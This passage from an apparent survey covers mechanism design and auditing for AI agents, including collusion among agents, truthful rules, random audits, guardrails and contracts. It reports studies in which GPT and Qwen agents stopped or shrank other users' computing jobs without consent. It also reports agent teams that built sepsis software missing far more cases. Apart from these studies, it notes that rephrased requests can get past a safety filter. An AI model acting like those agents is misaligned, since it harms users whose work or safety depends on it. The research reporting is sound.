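$$G_S = \max_{a_S} \sum_{i \in S} \big[u_i(a_S, s_{-S}) - u_i(s)\big].$$

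This test is stricter than strong equilibrium, since any deal that benefits every member also raises the total. It is also easier to run, because the total from a random joint deviation is an average of the totals from fixed joint actions, so the auditor only has to check the fixed ones. According to *Auction design in the presence of collusion* (2008), a cartel that can coordinate its members' bids and payments behaves in a sense as a single agent. An auditor can therefore treat the group as one agent with a very long list of actions.

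Many games have no profile that is safe from every group. In *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) therefore look for the profile that gives groups the least to gain. They score a profile by the largest average gain per member that any group on a chosen list could achieve by deviating. In the two-seller example, the low-price equilibrium scores 4, because raising both prices increases each seller's profit from 2 to 6. The lowest possible score is 1, which the sellers reach by taking turns, with one charging the high price and the other the low price each day. Each then earns 5 on average. Either seller could raise its own average to 6 by always charging the low price, and the two together could each average 6 by always charging the high price.

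The score counts only what the members gain. Taking turns earns the sellers a total of 10 a day instead of the 4 they would earn by competing, so a designer who minimized the score could leave customers worse off.

Finding the profile with the lowest score is NP-hard, even if the list contains only single agents. But Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that works well when interactions are local. It uses a graph that links two agents if both affect the same agent's payoff, and its running time is exponential only in the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree. For example, the treewidth is 2 for a supply chain of fifty firms in which each firm's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its immediate neighbors. The algorithm doesn't help in an auction with fifty bidders where any bid can affect everyone, because the treewidth is 49.

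Liu and colleagues also argue that this exponential dependence is unavoidable, but their proof assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was disproved along with the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The NP-hardness results don't depend on that assumption. One of them shows that if a deviation counts only when every member gains, even approximating the lowest score is NP-hard for games with a small payoff table and a treewidth of 2.

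### Choosing which groups to check

The simplest way to reduce the work is to test only small groups, but larger groups can gain far more from a deal. Suppose ten agents, instead of one, valued the service in the cost-sharing example at 0.99. The price would fall to 1 only if all ten overstated their values. With side payments, a group of eleven could gain 98.9, but no group of three could gain more than 2.

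An auditor can also concentrate on agents with a common developer, operator or model. If five operators run ten agents each, 825 groups of two or three agents share an operator, out of 20,825 in total. If each operator keeps all its agents' profits, only their combined profit matters, so there are five groups to check. But with ten actions per agent, each group has $10^{10}$ joint actions. Checking only within operators misses deals between them, and it requires knowing who controls each agent. In the auction for A and B, an operator that entered under two names would look like two unrelated small bidders. Reading agents' messages may suggest other groups to test, but it cannot rule out hidden coordination.

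Collusion can be easier to sustain when one operator controls several agents. Suppose agents with values of 200 and 150 agree to bid 1 and 0 in a first-price auction. The second agent could break the deal by bidding 2 and win a task it values at 150. In a second-price auction, the first agent can keep its bid at 200, so the second has nothing to gain by breaking the deal. *Bidder collusion* (2006) shows more generally that a cartel that cannot control its members' bids can eliminate competition among them in second-price auctions but not in first-price ones. If the cartel can control the bids, as an operator running several agents can, it can eliminate competition in both.

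Agents that share a model may act alike without any agreement. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two resources, A and B. A group completed all eight of its jobs if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. When all nine agents in a group received the same number, 17 of 24 groups using the model Sol sent every request to A and completed six jobs. The other seven groups sent at most two requests to A and completed two to four jobs.

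The researchers then rearranged the same numbers so that each agent in a group had a different one. Total requests to A barely changed, from 160 to 158 out of 216, but nine groups now completed all eight jobs. The matching choices in the original groups had made them less productive, so similar behavior is poor evidence of collusion by itself. It does suggest an extra test that takes little computation. If fifty copies of a model receive the same input and tend to choose the same action, the auditor can check what happens when all fifty switch together, which means only ten cases if there are ten actions.

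### Mechanisms that resist small groups

Goldberg and Hartline studied mechanisms in which no group of $t$ or fewer agents can raise its total gain by lying. They proved that if each agent wants a single thing, such as one item, and $t$ is at least 2, the only such mechanisms are posted prices, where each agent gets a take-it-or-leave-it offer that does not depend on anyone's bid.

The reason is that a small lie costs an agent very little. If lying affects another agent's prospects at all, some lie will bring that agent more than it costs the liar, so the other agent can compensate the liar and still gain. In the second-price auction, the bidder with a value of 150 can bid 149 at no cost and save the winner 1.

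Posted prices can prevent collusion, but they give weak guarantees on revenue and total value. A seller that knows only that values lie between 1 and 300 cannot guarantee more than about 18% of the revenue from the best single price. With a limited number of items, no posted-price mechanism can guarantee any fixed share of the highest possible total value. In procurement, *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement* shows that if suppliers can trade money and units among themselves, a buyer must offer a fixed price per unit to prevent collusion.

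Goldberg and Hartline therefore also designed auctions that resist collusion by small groups with high probability rather than always. One sells unlimited copies of a product, such as a software license. For each price on a list, it counts the bidders willing to pay that much. It rounds each count down to the nearest point on a randomly shifted scale, where each point is twice the previous one. It then uses the rounded counts to estimate the revenue at each price, and charges every buyer the price with the highest estimate.

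Suppose 100 bidders would pay a certain price. Three colluders can move the count only between 97 and 103, which changes the rounded count only if a point on the scale falls in that range. The probability of this is

$$\log_2\frac{103}{97} \approx 0.087.$$

With 1,000 bidders, the chance that three colluders can affect the rounded count falls to about 0.9%. But because each rounding point is twice the previous one, the rounding can cost the seller up to half its revenue. If each point were only 1.1 times the previous one, the rounding would cost at most 9% of revenue, but three colluders could affect a count of 100 bidders 63% of the time.

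A similar auction for $k$ identical items resists groups of $t$ agents except with a probability on the order of $t/k$. It guarantees only 1/32 of the highest possible total value, although it may do much better in practice. These methods suit large markets but offer no useful protection when two agents compete for one task.

### Bad outcomes without collusion

A group may have a lot to gain from acting together because its members are failing to cooperate, like the hare hunters in the stag hunt. The members of a cartel have already made this gain because they already act together.

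*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that served different users and shared a limited resource. It compared teams of agents that could message one another with a single coordinator that served everyone. The table shows how close each came to the best possible result. For the clinic, it instead shows how often the clinic both gave an urgent patient an appointment in time and rebooked the patient who had to give one up.

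| Shared resource | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for merging code | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

Much of this looks like poor coordination. When Sonnet 5 agents shared a computing budget, 66% of them took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group orders and bookings, one user's special request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not read the message by the time it ordered. The researchers reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the agent honored the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule.

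The coordinator also had an advantage partly because it had every user's information in one place. With GPT-5.6-sol, the clinic team trailed the coordinator by 36 points when facts about a patient arrived over several calls, but by only 4 when they arrived in a single call.

When agents shared a computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones. Runs with this interference usually had higher total scores, so a high total score for the group can hide harm to some of its members.

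In *Aligning AI Teams*, by Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), the agents had no conflicting interests. One manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model, built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The task came from earlier work by Shen, Zhu and colleagues on how groups of individually aligned agents can behave badly.

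With Claude Mythos Preview, software written by a team of agents caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than software written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for two other models. Missing more cases also saved money, so the teams chose a different trade-off between the two goals. But no agent benefited personally from a missed case, so an incentive audit would have found nothing to correct.

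Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent keeps to its own task and leaves the safety of the whole system to others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice missed cases and try to fix them. Single agents' average advantage across the five models fell from 24 points to 4 after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviors. This is a statistical association, but an experiment supports the explanation. The share of cases caught rose by 26 points when the researchers made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, while having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

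## Changing the rules when an audit fails

When an audit finds that agents can profit by lying, the designer can look for new rules, punish lies or restrict what the agents do. These changes can be easier to find than to evaluate, so the designer may have a good policy without knowing how much incentive to lie remains.

### Searching for truthful rules

Automated mechanism design treats the choice of rules as an optimization problem. The designer lists the agents' possible types and the possible outcomes, and sets a goal, such as maximizing the expected total payoff. A computer then looks for the best rules under which no agent gains by lying about its type.

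Under the revelation principle, the designer can consider only truthful rules without giving up any achievable outcome. If the designer can work out which lies the agents would tell under any given mechanism, the designer can add an interface that accepts honest reports and converts them into those lies. The outcomes stay the same, and no agent has a reason to lie to the interface.

*Complexity of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) gives an example in which a mechanism picks one of three outcomes, X, Y or Z, for two agents and cannot use payments. Only the first agent has private information, and its two types are equally likely.

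| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, low type | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| First agent, high type | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Second agent | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A designer who knew the agent's type would choose Z for the low type and X for the high type, for an average total of 6. But a low-type agent would then claim to be the high type, because X is worth 1 to it and Z is worth nothing.

Let $p_X$, $p_Y$ and $p_Z$ be the probabilities of the outcomes after a report of "low", and $q_X$, $q_Y$ and $q_Z$ the probabilities after a report of "high". The designer maximizes

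$$\tfrac12\,(p_X + 2p_Y + 4p_Z) + \tfrac12\,(8q_X + 2q_Y + 4q_Z)$$

subject to

$$p_X + 2p_Y \ge q_X + 2q_Y, \qquad 8q_X + 2q_Y \ge 8p_X + 2p_Y,$$

with each set of probabilities adding up to 1. The first inequality makes honesty optimal for the low type, and the second does the same for the high type. Everything is linear, so this is a linear program.

The best solution chooses X for the high type and tosses a coin between Y and Z for the low type. A low-type agent then expects 1 whether it lies or not, and the average total is 5.5. To see that no truthful rule does better, add half of $p_X + 2p_Y - q_X - 2q_Y$ to the objective. This cannot lower it, because the first constraint makes the added amount at least zero. The result is

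$$\tfrac12\,(2p_X + 4p_Y + 4p_Z) + \tfrac12\,(7q_X + 4q_Z) \le 2 + 3.5 = 5.5.$$

Without the coin, the best truthful rule gives the low type Y and the high type X, for an average of 5.

Randomizing also makes the search easier. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a deterministic truthful mechanism can reach a given expected total, even with two agents. This holds for both dominant-strategy and Bayesian truthfulness.

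The proof for dominant strategies starts from a graph and gives each agent one type per point. If both agents report the same point, the mechanism can pick a generous outcome, worth 2 to each agent whatever its type, or a modest one, worth 1 to each if both are honest. If they report two linked points, the mechanism can reach the target only by favoring one agent and leaving the other with 1. The agent left with 1 would copy its rival's report if that led to a generous outcome. Two linked points therefore cannot both have generous outcomes, so the designer has to find a large set of points with no links between them, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

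A randomized mechanism can mix outcomes in any proportion, so a linear program can find the best such mechanism in time polynomial in the number of type combinations. With two agents, 100 types each and ten outcomes, the program has 100,000 unknown probabilities and about two million dominant-strategy constraints, or about 20,000 Bayesian ones. A program of that size is manageable. But if ten agents each report a whole number from 0 to 300, there are about $6 \times 10^{24}$ combinations of reports, and the program needs a separate set of probabilities for each. If agents report through prompts, there are even more combinations.

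The designer could shorten the list by grouping similar types, but an agent whose true type is missing from the list might then gain by lying. Menus and learned auctions avoid listing every type, but they usually don't guarantee the best rules.

### Fines and random checks

A designer can also keep the rules and check some reports afterwards. In the first-price auction with one rival, an agent with a value of 200 gains 33.3 by bidding 100. Suppose the auctioneer requires bids to equal true values, sometimes checks them against the principals' records, and fines liars 200. If a check exposes a lie with probability $q$, lying stops paying when

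$$200q \ge 33.3,$$

or when $q$ is at least one in six. The designer has to set $q$ for the type with the most to gain. An agent with a value of 300 can gain 75, so deterring it with the same fine takes a detection probability of three in eight.

These figures assume that the checks never flag an honest agent. Honest bidders earn nothing in this auction, so if even 1% of them were wrongly fined, each would expect to lose 2 per auction and would do better to stay away.

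The designer can instead pay agents and withhold the payment from those it catches lying. Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design*, prove that large enough payments can make any rule for choosing outcomes truthful, provided every lie has some chance of detection. This can be expensive, since if that chance is 1%, deterring a lie that would gain an agent 33.3 takes a payment of about 3,330 to every honest agent. Given a list of the possible types, an efficient algorithm can find the cheapest payments that make honesty optimal.

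### Deciding which reports to audit

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, asked how an agency should use a limited number of audits. Their agency scores applicants partly on information that the applicants supply, and gives a resource worth 1 to everyone above a threshold. An applicant who fails an audit loses the resource and pays a fine $c$. If the agency audits a report with probability $\phi$, a lie that lifts an applicant over the threshold gains

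$$1 - (1+c)\,\phi$$

on average. With ten audits for forty suspicious reports, $\phi$ is 1/4, so a fine of 1 leaves an expected gain of 0.5 and a fine of 3 leaves none.

The best policy is to audit all suspicious reports with equal probability. If the agency audited some less often, liars would choose to make those reports. A report is suspicious if it passes the threshold but the applicant's true type could have failed, given what the agency already knows. Deciding whether a report is suspicious can require solving a logical formula, which makes the best policy NP-hard to compute in general. The best policy is easy to compute when suspicious reports are easy to recognize.

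If there are only $k$ units of the resource and the top $k$ scores receive them, finding the best policy is NP-hard even with four applicants. Estornell and colleagues prove that dividing $B$ audits at random among the top $k$ leaves a gain from lying at most

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{(1+c)B}{k}\Big)$$

larger than under the best policy. With 100 homes, 20 audits and a fine of 4, this is zero, so random auditing is optimal. With a fine of 1 the bound is 0.6, which says little when a home is worth 1.

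Calculating how much incentive remains is harder than choosing whom to audit. An applicant's chance of an audit depends on how many others submit suspicious reports, and computing that chance exactly can be #P-hard even with two applicants and a simple audit policy. The agency can estimate the chance by simulation if it can recognize suspicious reports quickly.

### Enough audits to rule out mass lying

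The calculations so far assume that everyone else is honest. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) instead evaluates an audit policy by its worst equilibrium. In one of the paper's examples, half the agents have a low type and half have a high type. The designer pays 1 for a low report and 2 for a high one, and the penalty for a false high report is 4. A low-type agent therefore gains by lying if the designer audits high reports with probability below 1/4.

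Each audit costs the designer 1, so the designer wants to audit as little as possible. At an audit rate just above 1/4, everyone is honest and the designer earns almost 1.875 per agent. At exactly 1/4, low-type agents are indifferent, and in the worst equilibrium they all lie and the designer earns 0.25. No audit rate is exactly optimal, because the designer can improve on any rate above 1/4 by moving slightly closer to 1/4. An efficient algorithm finds policies as close to optimal as the designer wants, but a sensible designer would leave some margin above 1/4.

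A fixed number of audits creates a further problem, because honest reporting and everyone claiming the high type can both be equilibria. Suppose there are 1,000 agents and 200 audits. If everyone is honest, 500 agents report the high type and the designer can audit 40% of them, which is more than enough to deter lying. If everyone claims the high type, the designer can audit only 20%, and agents gain by lying.

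The full version of *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* gives the number of audits needed to avoid this. Among $n$ agents, it is an equilibrium for everyone to claim the highest type, under any policy within the budget, if the number of audits is at most

$$n \cdot \frac{\text{highest payment} - \text{second-highest payment}}{\text{penalty for falsely claiming the highest type}}.$$

In the example, this is 250 audits. If slightly more are available, the designer can announce that it will use all of them on high reports if there are too many such reports. It would then need to carry out only about 125 audits when everyone is honest. Doubling the penalty would halve both numbers.

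These results assume a very large population and audits that always detect a lie. Das and colleagues leave small populations and unreliable audits as open problems. They also find that when audits are costly and most agents have the highest type, the designer can do better by letting everyone claim that type.

### When the best rules rely on lies

Checks can also make some lies impossible while leaving others undetectable. Suppose suppliers have small, medium or large capacity, and each can exaggerate by at most one grade. They all want a contract, but the buyer wants only medium and large suppliers. If the buyer accepts reports of "medium", small suppliers will claim to be medium. If it accepts only reports of "large", medium suppliers will claim to be large and get contracts, but small suppliers cannot.

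The buyer gets exactly the outcome it wanted because the medium suppliers lie. No truthful rule achieves this outcome without payments, so the revelation principle fails. An interface that changed the agents' reports for them would not make truthful reporting work, because it would have to accept "medium" from medium suppliers, and small suppliers could then report "medium" too. An auditor who counted false reports would wrongly conclude that these rules had failed.

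In *Alternatives to Truthfulness are Hard to Recognize*, Auletta, Penna and colleagues studied how hard such rules are to find. To decide whether a truthful rule produces the desired outcomes without payments, it is enough to check each lie that an agent could get away with. Deciding whether any rule produces them, truthful or not, is NP-hard even with one agent and two outcomes. The problem is easy if each type can pass for at most one other, as in the supplier example, but Caragiannis and colleagues show that it becomes NP-hard once types can pass for two others.

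The revelation principle does hold if agents can chain their lies. If small suppliers that can pass for medium could also pass for any type that a medium supplier can pass for, the buyer could again consider only truthful rules. A designer can check this condition quickly.

### Constraints on an agent's actions

Instead of changing the mechanism, a designer can add a guardrail, such as a spending limit, to the agents themselves. Dube proves that a guardrail can undermine a principal's reason to be honest with its own agent. Let $a^*$ be the best action for the principal that the agent would take after some report, and suppose that it is unique. A guardrail maps the agent's chosen action to another that the agent could already have produced. It cannot do all of the following at once:

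- make the action that follows an honest report differ from $a^*$;
- keep honest reporting optimal;
- leave $a^*$ available through some report.

The proof is as follows. If $a^*$ is still available, it earns the principal strictly more than any other available action. Honest reporting is then optimal only if it leads to $a^*$, that is, only if the honest action is $a^*$.

Dube also shows how the loss divides. Let $U(a)$ be the principal's expected payoff from action $a$, let $h$ be the action after an honest report, and let $b$ be the best action still available under the guardrail. The guardrail reduces the best available payoff by $\kappa = U(a^*) - U(b)$, and the principal can gain $W = U(b) - U(h)$ by lying. Adding these gives

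$$\kappa + W = U(a^*) - U(h).$$

If the guardrail moves the honest action at least a given distance from $a^*$, and every action at least that far away causes the principal a loss of at least δ, then $\kappa + W \ge \delta$. The designer can choose how to divide the loss between $\kappa$ and $W$ but cannot reduce the total below δ.

For example, an agent with a value of 200 in the first-price auction would normally bid 100. Each guardrail in the table reduces that bid to 64, which costs the principal 4.3.

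| Guardrail | Best bid still available | Reduction in best payoff, κ | Gain from lying, $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the part of a bid above 40 to two-fifths | 100 | 0 | 4.3 |
| The same, with a maximum bid of 80 | 80 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Maximum bid of 64 | 64 | 4.3 | 0 |

The first guardrail comes from Dube's test of 25 models. Under the last guardrail, the principal has no reason to lie, because no false report produces a better bid than a truthful one.

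Designers can also build the constraint into the agent's choice, so that the agent picks the best allowed action for the type its principal reports. Honest reporting is then optimal for the principal, provided the agent serves its principal and compares the options correctly. A filter that changes the agent's choice afterwards does not guarantee this, although a strict limit like the maximum bid of 64 can keep honest reporting optimal.

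Dube applies this to language models. If a safety filter alters an answer but a rephrased request still produces the original, users have a reason to misdescribe what they want. When the answer that is best for the user is one the designer wants to prevent, the designer should accept the loss of capability and make that answer unavailable however users phrase the request.

A guardrail that looks harmless for each agent can still hurt the group. In Dube's version of the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both choose the stag, a hunter who chooses the hare gets 3, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. Suppose each hunter's principal has one of two equally likely types, and honest reports lead to the stag for one type and the hare for the other. Against a partner whose principal reports honestly, the hare earns 3 and the stag earns 2 on average, so a guardrail that forbids the stag preserves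 each hunter's best action. But it removes the equilibrium in which both hunt the stag, and so reduces the highest equilibrium total from 8 to 6. A guardrail that preserves each agent's best action does no such harm in a second-price auction where agents bid the values they are told, because that action is best whatever the others do.

### Paying for results instead of reports

Sometimes the designer doesn't need reports and can instead pay agents when a project succeeds. The agents then have no types to lie about, but the designer cannot see how much effort they make. *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which each agent chooses a set of costly actions and receives a fixed share of the project's value if it succeeds.

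Suppose a project is worth 1 and two agents can each work at a cost of 0.1. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if both work, 0.3 if one does and 0 if neither does. If its partner works, an agent with a share of $\alpha$ also works when

$$0.8\alpha - 0.1 \ge 0.3\alpha,$$

or when α is at least 0.2. Paying each agent 0.2 leaves the designer with an expected 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. But at those shares it is also an equilibrium for neither to work, because an agent working alone would lose 0.04 on average. To rule that out, the designer can raise one agent's share to just over 1/3, so that it works regardless. This reduces the designer's payoff to about 0.37.

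Ezra and colleagues let the designer choose among a contract's equilibria. This avoids the extra payment, but the designer has to find the best equilibrium. The designer also has to search over contracts, but can limit the search to critical contracts, which pay each agent just enough to sustain some equilibrium. For several important kinds of project, efficient methods find the best contract for a single agent. With two agents, any one of three problems can make the search hard even when the other two are easy.

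| How the agents' actions combine | Number of critical contracts | Finding the critical contracts | Finding a contract's best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action makes the others more valuable | can be more than polynomial | easy if there are few | easy |
| Each action has a fixed weight, but some make others redundant | polynomial | easy | hard |
| Certain other cases where actions are substitutes | polynomial | hard | easy |

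When actions reinforce one another, the designer can find the best equilibrium of a contract by starting with every agent taking every action and letting agents drop actions until none wants to change. Choosing among the many possible contracts is harder. If one agent's share stays fixed, raising the other's changes this equilibrium at most once per action. But if one share rises while the other falls, the agents can pass through a huge number of different equilibria. Ezra and colleagues use this to encode an NP-complete problem and prove that no efficient deterministic method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best payoff unless P = NP.

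When actions are substitutes, paying one agent more can make the other do less. A very good equilibrium may then exist at only one pair of shares. An algorithm that learns about the project by querying its success probabilities and the best equilibria of contracts may need exponentially many queries to find that pair. This result does not depend on any unproved assumption.

When agents hide effort instead of information, there is therefore no need to list types or average over them, but choosing among equilibria and searching over rules can still be intractable. Efficient approximations exist when two sets of actions together never achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone. For $n$ agents, Ezra and colleagues guarantee a payoff on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the best possible, and earlier work shows that no efficient method can do much better in general. With 100 agents, that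 is about a tenth, ignoring constants.
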